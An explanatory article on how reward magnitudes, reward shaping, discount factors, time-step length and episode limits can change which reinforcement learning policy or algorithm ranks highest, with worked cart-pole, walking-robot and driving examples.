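# How reward magnitudes, time-step length and episode limits change reinforcement learning comparisons

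## What a comparison ranks, and the settings that define the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions yield the most reward. Researchers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles, games and industrial plants. To compare two controllers, or two methods of training them, they usually add up the reward each one collects and rank the larger total higher. The total also depends on how many points a success or a collision is worth, how often the program acts, and when the experimenter cuts an attempt short. Papers often treat these choices as details of the set-up, but changing any of them can reverse the ranking.

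### A pole on a cart

In cart-pole, a common practice task, a cart must move back and forth to balance a pole attached to it by a free hinge. Gymnasium, a software library of test tasks, contains a widely used version. According to its *Cart Pole* documentation, the learning program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. Before each push, it receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of +1. The attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps.

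The agent is the program that chooses the pushes, and the environment is everything else, including the computation of the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Push toward the side the pole leans toward" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns the four numbers into a probability of pushing left. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a policy that keeps the pole up for 320 steps gets a return of 320.

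Many algorithms maximise a discounted return instead, in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, shows that an endless stream of +1 rewards adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. The same expression gives the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter much. On cart-pole, a policy that lasts 200 steps has 40 per cent of the undiscounted return of a policy that lasts 500. With γ = 0.99, the two returns are about 87 and 99, a much smaller gap.

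### Policies, trained policies and algorithms

When a paper reports that "A beats B", A and B may be fixed policies, policies from particular training runs, or the training algorithms.

Fixed policies are the simplest to compare. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) writes J(π) for the performance metric, and policy A is better than policy B if J(A) is larger than J(B). J is normally an expected value over all sources of randomness, including random starting positions. It can't be observed directly, so the experimenter estimates it by running many episodes and taking the mean. Comparing two hand-written rules for balancing the pole requires only these estimates.

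Evaluating one trained policy gives little information about how the next training run will turn out. *Gym-ANM* (2021), a set of tasks about managing electricity distribution networks, uses a common evaluation procedure. The experimenter pauses training at regular intervals, runs the current policy for several episodes in a separate copy of the environment, and averages the discounted returns. This average describes only that policy. Another training run starts from different random weights, explores different actions and may produce a different policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) therefore distinguishes the training run, a sequence of updates that leads to a trained agent, from the performance of that agent.

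Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines an algorithm as a process that receives a task and produces a policy. Ranking algorithms therefore requires many runs and a decision about how to count failed runs and tuning effort. That decision can matter more than the best scores. In the experiments of *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), all the algorithms came close to the optimum after proper tuning, so a comparison of only the best tuned policies would have shown nearly a tie. The algorithms differed mainly in how often they performed well and how often they diverged.

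The length of training also affects a comparison. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a short experiment measures early learning. If the learning curve is still climbing at the end, the experiment was probably short in this sense. One algorithm can lead after 100,000 steps and another after a million, and the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Training reward and performance metric

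The reward that drives the training need not be the number that decides the comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward as the training signal and metrics as the way people judge the system. Its example is a controller for a communication network, with the reward

r = w₁ × service quality − w₂ × energy use − w₃ × abruptness of control.

The weights set the relative magnitudes of the reward terms. Doubling w₂ lowers a controller's return even when its behavior, latency and packet loss are unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends reporting quantities such as latency, packet loss, energy and constraint violations separately, rather than only the summed reward.

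*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) shows how far a return can diverge from the quantity of interest. The study trained network defenders with five reward functions and judged them all by one "ground-truth" score. In experiments with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and the smaller of two action sets, it also changed the environment so that attacker and defender moved in random order instead of attacker first. Under a reward function with only sparse positive rewards, the ground-truth score rose from 0.9 to 7.7 after this change, while the mean episodic reward fell from 100 to 8.4. Under one with only sparse penalties, both rose, the score from 8.0 to 12.2 and the reward from −10.8 to −0.1, so the rewards could not have been used in place of the score.

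A common metric also lets researchers compare reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) trained three learning algorithms on each candidate reward, using 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate and ten random seeds. It then averaged the results on a separate evaluation metric, so that one lucky combination of algorithm and settings was less likely to decide which reward looked best.

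Training and evaluation can use the same reward terms but discount them differently. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted return, but researchers usually measure final performance as the average undiscounted return over the last several episodes, a mismatch that *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) discusses at length. Castro accepts that the mismatch may be desirable, as a kind of test condition, and asks authors to state both discount factors. Algorithms may be trained with different discount factors but have to be evaluated with the same one.

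### The settings that make up a task

The task specification consists of the environment, the reward function, the discount factor, the time-step length, the termination conditions and the episode limit. Several of these terms have technical meanings that are easy to confuse.

The time-step length, Δt, is the simulated or real time between an agent's consecutive decisions. If a cart-pole simulation advances 0.02 seconds per step, 500 steps equal ten seconds of balancing. At 0.01 seconds per step, they equal five seconds, and a reward of +1 per step adds up to twice as much per second.

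Action repeat, or frame skip, means holding each chosen action for several frames of the simulator. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of Atari 2600 games in use since 2013, the usual value is four, so 200 million frames of play contain 50 million decisions. Castro varied this value for DQN, a deep-learning algorithm from 2015, on five games and found that it can have a large effect on performance.

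Termination occurs when an event in the task ends the episode, such as a fall, a collision or arrival at a destination. A timeout, also called truncation, occurs when the episode ends only because it has reached the episode limit, whatever the state at that moment. In cart-pole, the episode terminates if the pole tips past 12 degrees and times out if the pole is still upright at step 500.

Bootstrapping means using the learner's own value estimate of the next state in place of rewards not yet observed. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to γ times that estimate, and moves its estimate for the previous state towards the sum. A terminal state has a value of zero, but a state at a timeout generally does not. Many programs ignored this difference, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

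Tasks with the same name can differ in these settings. Gymnasium's cart-pole has a limit of 500 steps in its current version and 200 in the earlier one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a cart-pole with a limit of 300 steps. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) uses a version from the physics simulator MuJoCo with a limit of 1,000 steps, a continuous force instead of two fixed pushes, and failure at 0.2 radians, slightly less than 12 degrees. A return of 200 is the maximum in Gymnasium's earlier version but a fifth of the maximum in the MuJoCo version.

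### How a setting changes the verdict

A setting can change the task itself so that a different policy becomes best, or it can change how well an algorithm learns the same best policy.

Changing the cart-pole reward can change the task. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) uses a reward of cos²(πx/2L) per step, where x is the cart's position and the track ends at ±L, and −100 on the final step. The per-step reward falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. Suppose one policy holds the cart at the centre but drops the pole on step 400, while another keeps the pole up for 500 steps with the cart halfway to the edge. With +1 per step, they score 400 and 500, so the second ranks higher. With the modified reward, the first ranks higher because it scores 399 − 100 = 299, while the second receives 0.5 per step and scores at most 250.

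No learning took place in this example, so a better algorithm could not undo the reversal. Even a perfect optimiser would optimise for the new reward. With +1 per step, all policies that last 500 steps are equally good wherever the cart stands, while the modified reward favours those that keep it near the middle.

A setting can affect learning without changing which policy is best. In *GNNRL-Smoothing* (2024), an agent moves the nodes of a mesh used in engineering simulation to improve the shape of the cells, and the experiment varied the episode length from 2 to 32 steps. According to the paper, the best strategy is the same at every length, but training is easier with short episodes. The trained agents smoothed slightly worse as the episodes grew longer. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor also preserves the ranking of policies, though it can disrupt learning.

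The discount factor γ can be part of the task or part of the learner. Castro notes that a policy's value depends on γ, so the best policy does too. But if performance is measured as an undiscounted sum of rewards, the γ used in training belongs to the learner, and Knox and colleagues treat it as part of the solution rather than the problem. A poor choice of γ can still hurt performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts an evolutionary algorithm as the algorithm searches for a string of ones. A DDQN agent matched a policy derived from theory on 50-bit strings but fell 8 per cent short of it on 100-bit strings. The paper conjectures that performance tends to drop when episodes outlast the effective horizon, because rewards beyond it hardly count in training.

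More training or a better algorithm can correct poor learning, but if the reward favours the wrong policy, either one only makes that policy more likely. Knox and colleagues found the two problems hard to separate in research on autonomous driving. They examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Most compared trained policies on metrics other than return, and only three reported return at all. Without the return, a reader cannot easily tell whether frequent collisions came from an algorithm that optimised its reward badly or from a reward that penalised them too little. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a reward has to let the agent learn efficiently and also lead to the behaviour its designers intended, and that these two demands often conflict.

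A sound comparison therefore starts with defining the task and the performance metric, before any training. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned by watching one algorithm learn will tend to favour that algorithm in later comparisons. The next step is to check the reward by hand, by computing the returns of a few imagined episodes, as with the two cart-pole policies. This takes almost no effort and can reveal a reward that gives the wrong behaviour a higher return. Once the relative magnitudes are settled, the experimenter can choose a reward scale that suits the learning algorithm, and then test whether the ranking holds under other reasonable time steps, episode limits and reward weights. The final report should include the full task specification as well as the scores.

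## Which reward changes can reverse a ranking

Some changes to a reward function preserve every ranking of policies, and a few lines of algebra are enough to identify them. Policies are ranked here by their expected return J(π). They are fixed unless stated otherwise, so how well an algorithm learns does not affect the ranking.

### A common factor and a constant

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a doesn't change how policies rank. Each episode's return G becomes aG, so each policy's expected return J(π) becomes aJ(π), and if J(A) is larger than J(B), aJ(A) is larger than aJ(B). Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, compares this to changing the unit of measurement and notes that the factor has to be positive. A negative factor would reverse the ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that the result holds however the environment responds to actions. Multiplying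 the rewards does change the gaps between policies. With a = 100, a lead of 50 points becomes a lead of 5,000, so the size of a lead means little to a reader who doesn't know the reward scale.

Adding a constant c to every reward is less innocent. An episode of T steps gains cT, so the expected undiscounted return becomes

J′(π) = J(π) + c × (mean episode length under π).

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies if all episodes last equally long. This is true of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because its episodes always run to the time limit, which is 1,000 steps by default according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020). In the related tasks Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid, episodes also end when the robot falls, so the constant changes the total reward more for policies that stay up longer.

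If policy A earns 20 in 10 steps and policy B earns 30 in 40 steps, B ranks higher. With a penalty of 1 per step, A scores 20 − 10 = 10 and B scores 30 − 40 = −10, so A ranks higher. The two tie at a penalty of one third per step, and any larger penalty reverses the original order.

Discounting weakens this effect, because adding a constant c to every reward changes the return of a T-step episode by only c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Suppose A earns a discounted return of 20 in 10 steps and B earns 30 in 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers A's return by 9.6 and B's by 33.1, which still reverses the order. With γ = 0.9, it lowers them by 6.5 and 9.9, and B stays ahead by 20.1 to 13.5. The effective horizon is then only 10 steps, so the penalty on most of B's extra steps is heavily discounted. If episodes never end, every policy's return changes by the same c/(1 − γ), and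 the ranking stays the same.

### Survival bonuses and early exits

Many walking tasks include a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every time step on which the robot has not fallen. Because episodes differ in length, this constant offset favours longer ones, which is why designers use it. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training walking robots, includes one to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive.

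The size of a survival bonus, added for each step an agent stays upright, can change which policy scores higher. For example, a runner might earn 3 points per step for speed but fall after 300 steps, while a stander earns nothing for speed but stays upright for all 1,000 steps. Without a bonus, the runner scores 900 and the stander scores 0. With a bonus of 1 per step they score 1,200 and 1,000, and with a bonus of 5 they score 2,400 and 5,000. They tie at a bonus of about 1.29. A slow walker that earns 1 point per step for speed and also lasts 1,000 steps beats the stander by 1,000 points at every bonus, since both collect the bonus equally often. A survival bonus therefore cannot make standing still the best policy if the agent can walk steadily for the whole episode.

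The Humanoid task gives 5 points per step for staying upright, so a robot can collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps, according to *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018). The paper tested augmented random search (ARS), which makes random changes to a simple policy's weights and moves the weights in the directions that raised the return. With the bonus in place, ARS found policies that did stand still for the full 1,000 steps. The paper describes these policies as likely local optima, because small changes to them make the robot fall and lose reward, although much better policies exist. The researchers therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour on Humanoid and also subtracted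 5 points per step during training.

The bonus had also distorted comparisons between algorithms. Researchers often count how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach a reward threshold, and earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for Humanoid. A robot that stands still passes the lower threshold halfway through an episode and comes within about 300 points of the higher one by the end. The 2018 paper used 6,000 instead.

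*Learning to Locomote* trained the Walker2D robot with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested all the policies without any bonus. The policies trained with a bonus of 1 scored much higher than the others. Trained with no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward and rarely discovered a basic gait. Trained with a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. The paper used only one learning algorithm, TD3, and warns that others may respond differently.

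In the same paper, the policy was especially prone to getting stuck standing still when it chose target angles for the joints, because one constant set of angles keeps the robot upright. Starting training from a wider range of positions, then returning to the original task once the robot could walk, solved the problem. This fix didn't change the reward, so the problem in that case was with the learning process.

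Negative rewards create the opposite incentive. If every step is penalized and a fall ends the episode, falling early can give the highest return. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrated this with a pendulum that a controller had to hold upright. When the simulation penalized every step and stopped once the pendulum tilted too far, a new local optimum appeared in which the controller tipped the pendulum over and so avoided further penalties. The paper suggests adding either a one-off penalty for termination or a bonus for every step survived.

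Raising the episode limit can increase the required termination penalty much more than the required survival bonus. Suppose balancing a pendulum gives a reward of −0.5 per step for 200 steps, while tipping it over gives −2 per step and ends the episode after 10 steps. The totals are −100 for balancing and −20 for tipping over. To rank balancing first, the designer needs a termination penalty above 80 or a survival bonus above about 0.42 per step. If the limit rises to 400 steps, the bonus only has to exceed about 0.46, but the penalty has to exceed 180, so a penalty chosen for the shorter limit may no longer be large enough.

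The pendulum paper also tested a different remedy, which used an exponential function to convert each cost into a reward between 0 and 1. No reward is then negative, so ending an episode early cannot increase the return. But the conversion changes more than the scale or offset of the rewards. The converted reward penalises large deviations less heavily than the squared cost does, so a policy with rare large errors can overtake one with frequent small errors. Optimisation was also slower with this reward.

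### Changing one term

Multiplying a single reward term changes how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. In an example by Humphrys, one action leads to a good event on each of the next four steps, and another leads to the best event on the fifth step, after which the two sequences are the same. Raising only the reward for the best event eventually makes the second action preferable. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the other steps, this happens when the best event's reward is about 5.2 times that of a good event.

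In an endless task, changing the reward values without changing their order can reverse a ranking only if there are at least three distinct values. If there are only two, such as one for success and one for everything else, multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant can turn any pair in which success is worth more into any other such pair, and neither operation changes the ranking.

Control tasks usually have several terms. The walking tasks in *Learning to Locomote* reward forward speed and subtract costs for control effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. Consider a simpler version,

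reward per step = speed − w × effort,

and three policies that all last 1,000 steps. The fast policy has an average speed of 3 and an average effort of 4. The slow policy has a speed of 2 and an effort of 1. The third policy stands still with no effort at all. The fast and slow policies tie when

3 − 4w = 2 − w, so w = 1/3.

Two policies tie when the effort weight w equals the difference in their speed divided by the difference in their effort. The fast policy scores 2,600 to the slow one's 1,900 at w = 0.1, but the slow policy leads 1,500 to 1,000 at w = 0.5. Above w = 2, standing still scores higher than both. Multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't change where these ties occur, but measuring effort in a different unit while keeping the same w does.

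A policy that is faster and uses less effort than another wins at every positive weight w. If one policy is faster but the other uses less effort, a reader who knows the speed and effort of both can calculate the weight at which they tie. The same calculation applies to collision penalties, which set how much progress makes up for a collision.

A designer can also avoid the trade-off by changing what earns the reward. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a legged robot to reach a target by the end of the episode. The paper explains that a policy rewarded for matching a commanded speed has to compromise between the main task and the penalties on the robot's movements. Rewarding the final position instead let the policy choose a gentler way of moving. But because the penalties were larger while the robot walked, the policy learned to wait until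 the last moment and then run for the target.

Reward clipping changes relative magnitudes too. Some programs for Atari games clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. A policy that collects ten rewards of 1 then beats one that collects a single reward of 100, because the 100 is clipped to 1. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues warn in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that clipping can prevent an algorithm from reaching the best policy for the original task.

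### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide the learner, such as a point for every metre a robot moves towards its goal. Agents can sometimes exploit these added rewards. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes early experiments in which an agent could keep collecting reward by repeatedly entering and leaving an area, because it gained reward for entering and lost none for leaving.

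In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe kind of hint in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A robot earns extra reward for moving closer to the goal and loses the same amount for moving away, apart from discounting. It therefore gets no net extra reward for walking in a circle.

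The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against its counterpart in the third, and so on. Only the two ends remain, so the shaped return is

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

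The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so −Φ(s₀) shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The other term, γ^T Φ(s_T), goes to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then preserves the order of all policies as well as the best one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make this explicit in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The 1999 paper also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than shaping, positive scaling or adding a constant can favour the wrong policy in some environment.

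In an episode that ends, the final state depends on the policy, and its potential can alter the ranking. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. The first brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second brings no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The starting state has a potential of 0. With the potentials included, reaching the first state earns 100 + 10γ and reaching the second earns 1,000γ. The second therefore earns more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use does.

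Setting Φ(s_T) = 0 for whichever state ends the episode solves this. In the example, the two final states then yield 100 and 0, as they did without shaping. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. This is not equivalent, because the cancellation stops one step sooner and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum.

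Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that stop at a step limit. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that with a limit of H steps, the shaped return still includes the term γ^H Φ(s_H), so optimising it is no longer the same as optimising the original return. The size of the error depends on the discount factor and the limit. With γ = 0.99, the final potential keeps about 37 per cent of its weight after 100 steps but less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000.

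*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of setting the final potential to zero. In a task with no reward except at the goal, every episode from the same start that misses the goal then has the same return, whether or not the agent came close. The paper keeps non-zero final potentials, which give the learner more guidance but lose the guarantee.

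Shaping also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change a ranking. Müller and Kudenko note that adding c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1), as long as no episode ends. If episodes do end and the final potential is zero, the last step would have to earn c/(1 − γ) instead of c to keep this equivalence. A survival bonus of 1 with γ = 0.99 would therefore leave the ranking unchanged only if the robot received 100 points instead of 1 on the step when it fell. Those 100 points would remove the incentive to stay up that the bonus was meant to create.

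Researchers have since extended the guarantee to more complicated hints. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adapts it to bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations, again by making the leftover term at the end of the episode zero. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a safe shaping reward in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy.

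Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the form of extra reward that keeps the guarantee when the potential changes during training. If the potential changes from Φ_k to Φ_(k+1) during a step, the extra reward has to be γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s). The next step subtracts the same Φ_(k+1)(s′), so the terms still cancel. Using the newest potential for both states breaks the cancellation. Bahrpeyma also limits the guarantee to rewards added to the task reward, so it doesn't cover a learned reward that replaces the task reward.

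Preserving the ranking of policies does not guarantee that an agent will learn a good one quickly. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid and used the true value of each square as its potential, in theory the best possible guide. The best actions then had a shaped reward of zero, and all other actions had a negative shaped reward. Although the ranking of policies was the same in every run, the agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0.01 but had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or 1.

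According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics applications use simpler reward hints that can change the best policy. The training return in these applications therefore reflects both the robot's success at the task and how closely it follows the hints.

### When a common factor does matter

The argument for a common factor assumes that the objective contains nothing except rewards. Some algorithms also maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm of this kind, pursues an objective of the form

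expected sum of (reward + α × entropy),

where the weight α sets how much randomness is worth. Multiplying the rewards by a gives

a × reward + α × entropy = a × [reward + (α/a) × entropy].

The outside factor does not affect which policy is best, but the entropy weight inside the bracket has changed from α to α/a. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the entropy weight by ten.

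Suppose a nearly deterministic policy has a return of 10 and a total entropy of 1, while a more random policy has a return of 8 and a total entropy of 5. If the objective is return plus α times entropy, with α = 1, the random policy leads by 13 to 11. Multiplying the rewards by ten while keeping α = 1 puts the nearly deterministic policy ahead by 101 to 85. The ranking reverses even though the nearly deterministic policy has the higher return in both cases. Two papers that use the same α with differently scaled rewards therefore report results for different objectives. If the algorithm instead adjusts α to hold entropy at a fixed level, the best policy no longer depends on the reward scale.

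Schaul and colleagues mention that the scale of the values also matters when an agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ), where the temperature τ is fixed. With τ = 1 and action values of 1 and 2, the agent takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. If all rewards are ten times larger, it almost always takes that action.

Averaging over tasks creates a similar problem. Suppose algorithm A has returns of 900 and 2 on two tasks, and algorithm B has 850 and 8. A has the higher average, 451 against 429. Multiplying the second task's rewards by 100 doesn't change the order within that task, but it changes the averages to 550 for A and 825 for B. The two algorithms tie at a factor of about 8.3. Each task's reward scale acts as a weight in the average, as w did for speed and effort, but nobody chose these weights for the comparison.

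Real benchmarks have far larger differences in scale. Schaul and colleagues found that returns vary by many orders of magnitude across 57 Atari games, because the games differ in reward size, reward frequency and episode length. A plain average over these games mostly reflects the few with the largest returns.

Rewards differ less between walking tasks, but enough to reverse a result. The 2018 random search paper lists the highest average return that ARS and PPO reached within a million steps on four tasks. The PPO values are approximate because the researchers read them off published graphs. The paper also gives reward thresholds for each task from earlier work. It doesn't average across tasks, but its numbers can be used to work out what averaging would do.

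| Task | Threshold | ARS | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 361 | about 110 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 3,047 | about 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 2,345 | about 1,900 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 894 | about 3,500 |
| Average return | | 1,662 | about 1,950 |
| Average share of threshold | | 74% | about 61% |

PPO has the higher average return even though ARS wins three of the four tasks, because PPO's lead on Walker2d is larger than its combined deficit on the other three. Dividing each return by its task's threshold before averaging puts ARS ahead. Neither average is definitive. The raw average is affected by unequal scales, while the threshold-based one assumes that the thresholds are equally hard to reach and that a return of zero means the same on every task. The assumption about zero is doubtful, because Hopper and Walker2d have survival bonuses and the other two tasks don't.

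*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* handled both scale and offset by rescaling the returns on each task so that the lowest across all runs and methods became 0 and the highest became 1, before combining four tasks. The result then depends on which methods are compared. In the example above, rescaling the average returns of A and B this way gives each algorithm a 1 on one task and a 0 on the other, so they tie. If a third algorithm with returns of 0 on both tasks is added, A averages 0.63 and B averages 0.97, although their original returns are the same as before.

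## Choosing the time-step length

A reward function that gives points at every step gives more points per second when the steps are shorter. Changing the time-step length Δt therefore changes the task, unless the experimenter adjusts the rewards and the discount factor to match. Even after this adjustment, Δt affects how well an algorithm learns.

### Running rewards and event rewards

Some rewards accrue over time, such as a charge for energy or a bonus for speed. Others belong to an event, such as a collision or an arrival. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, start from a task without steps and write its return as an integral,

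G = ∫ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) dt,

where t is the time in seconds, r is the reward per second and γ is the discount factor for one second. An agent that acts every Δt seconds collects a sum instead, and each step contributes r × Δt. A running reward per step therefore has to shrink in proportion to Δt. An event happens once however finely the designer divides time, so its reward stays the same.

Suppose a warehouse robot loses 0.1 points on every 100 ms step and 100 points if it drops its load. A fast policy takes 10 seconds per trip but drops the load at the end of 15 per cent of trips. A careful policy takes 20 seconds and never drops it. On average the fast policy scores −10 − 15 = −25 and the careful one −20, so the careful policy ranks first. If the designer halves the step to 50 ms and changes nothing else, the total step penalty for each trip doubles but the drop penalty does not. The scores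 become −20 − 15 = −35 and −40, so the fast policy ranks first, although the robot moves as before under both policies. Halving the penalty per step to 0.05 restores the original scores of −25 and −20.

If a task has only running rewards, omitting the factor Δt changes the reward scale but not the ranking. If it also has event rewards, the omission can change the ranking. A term's name doesn't always show its type. For example, a "kerb penalty" that the program applies on every step of contact is a running reward.

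A reward for the distance covered during a step should not be multiplied by the step length Δt. It already shrinks with the step, and over an episode it adds up to the total distance whatever Δt is. Farrahi (2021), in *Investigating Two Policy Gradient Methods Under Different Time Discretizations*, used a simulated robot arm whose reward combines the change in the fingertip's distance to a target with penalties for using electricity and for a joint stuck at its limit. After shortening the simulator's time step from 16.5 to 2 ms, Farrahi rescaled the two penalties but not the change in distance.

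Penalties on jerky control often use the squared change in the action from one step to the next. For a smooth movement, halving Δt halves each change, quarters its square and doubles the number of steps, so the total penalty falls by half. Dividing the squared change by Δt removes this dependence.

The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic is also a running reward, collected at every step, so halving the step length doubles the amount the agent collects per second. In *PhiBE-Q-Learning*, Zhu (2026) corrects for this in a conventional learner by setting its entropy weight to λΔt, where λ is the weight in continuous time and Δt is the step length.

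### Discount factors in seconds

After t seconds the agent has taken t/Δt steps, so a reward at that moment has a weight of γ^(t/Δt). To keep the same weight with a new step length Δt′, the designer needs

γ′ = γ^(Δt′/Δt).

A discount factor γ of 0.99 at 100 ms is equivalent to about 0.995 at 50 ms and 0.961 at 400 ms. The effective horizon in seconds, Δt/(1−γ), is about 10 seconds in all three cases. If γ stays at 0.99 while Δt shrinks, the horizon shrinks too, and the agent gives less weight to later rewards.

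Knox and colleagues collected the step lengths and discount factors of ten papers on autonomous driving, partly by writing to the researchers. Seven of the ten have definite values for both:

| Driving task | Step | γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 s away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving on navigation commands | 100 ms | 0.9 | 1 s | below 0.01% |
| Race driving | 33 ms | 0.99 | 3.3 s | 5% |
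| Town driving along a computed route | 100 ms | 0.99 | 10 s | 37% |
| Crossing an intersection | 200 ms | 0.99 | 20 s | 61% |
| Town driving with action repeat | 400 ms | 0.99 | 40 s | 78% |
| High-level manoeuvres | about 1 s | 0.99 | 100 s | 90% |
| Driving with lane-change decisions | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s | 95% |

Of the other three papers, one doesn't discount. Another uses a discount factor of 0.99, but its first author didn't know how much simulated time a frame represents. The third probably uses 0.99 with 100 ms steps.

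Most of these papers use a discount factor of 0.99, but their step lengths differ, so the horizon ranges from 3.3 to 200 seconds. Readers therefore need the step length as well as the discount factor to judge how far ahead an agent plans. A racing agent gives a crash ten seconds ahead a twentieth of the weight of an immediate one, while an agent with two-second steps hardly discounts it. In the paper with γ = 0.9, a collision two seconds ahead has about 12 per cent of its full weight.

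In the paper with 400 ms steps, the simulator computes a reward every 100 ms, but the agent holds each action for four frames, receives the sum of the four rewards and applies γ = 0.99 once per decision. The horizon is therefore 40 seconds. Combining γ with the 100 ms reward interval would wrongly give 10 seconds, a horizon that would require a γ of 0.961 per decision. Summing the rewards preserves their relative magnitudes, because the running rewards from all four frames add up while a collision counts once. The episode limit of 500 steps is measured in frames, so it lasts 50 seconds.

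With an undiscounted performance metric, converting γ keeps the learner's horizon constant in seconds but doesn't affect the task.

### Why action values draw together

Even after a correct conversion, many algorithms learn badly with very short steps. Q-learning and its deep-learning variants estimate Q(s, a), the expected return if an agent takes action a in state s for one step and then follows its policy. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from the first step in s.

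Over one short step, the agent collects r(s, a)Δt and arrives in a nearby state s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a)Δt + γ^Δt V(s′).

How far the state moves depends on the action and on the length of the step. If F(s, a) is the rate at which the action changes the state, then s′ is approximately s + F(s, a)Δt. For a state described by a single number, the value changes by about V′(s)F(s, a)Δt, where V′(s) is the slope of V. Subtracting the expression for action b from the one for action a leaves

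Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ Δt × [r(s, a) − r(s, b) + V′(s)(F(s, a) − F(s, b))].

Nothing in the bracket depends on Δt, so the gap in value between the two actions is proportional to the step length. A wrong action does less harm when steps are shorter because the agent can correct it sooner.

Suppose the best action in some state has a value of 100, and another action loses 5 points per second for as long as the agent takes it. The second action's value is 99.5 with 100 ms steps, 99.95 with 10 ms steps and 99.995 with 1 ms steps. A neural network whose estimates are wrong by 0.1 would prefer the right action at 100 ms, but at 10 ms its errors could easily reverse the order. The exact values rank the actions correctly at every step length, but shorter steps make that ranking harder to learn.

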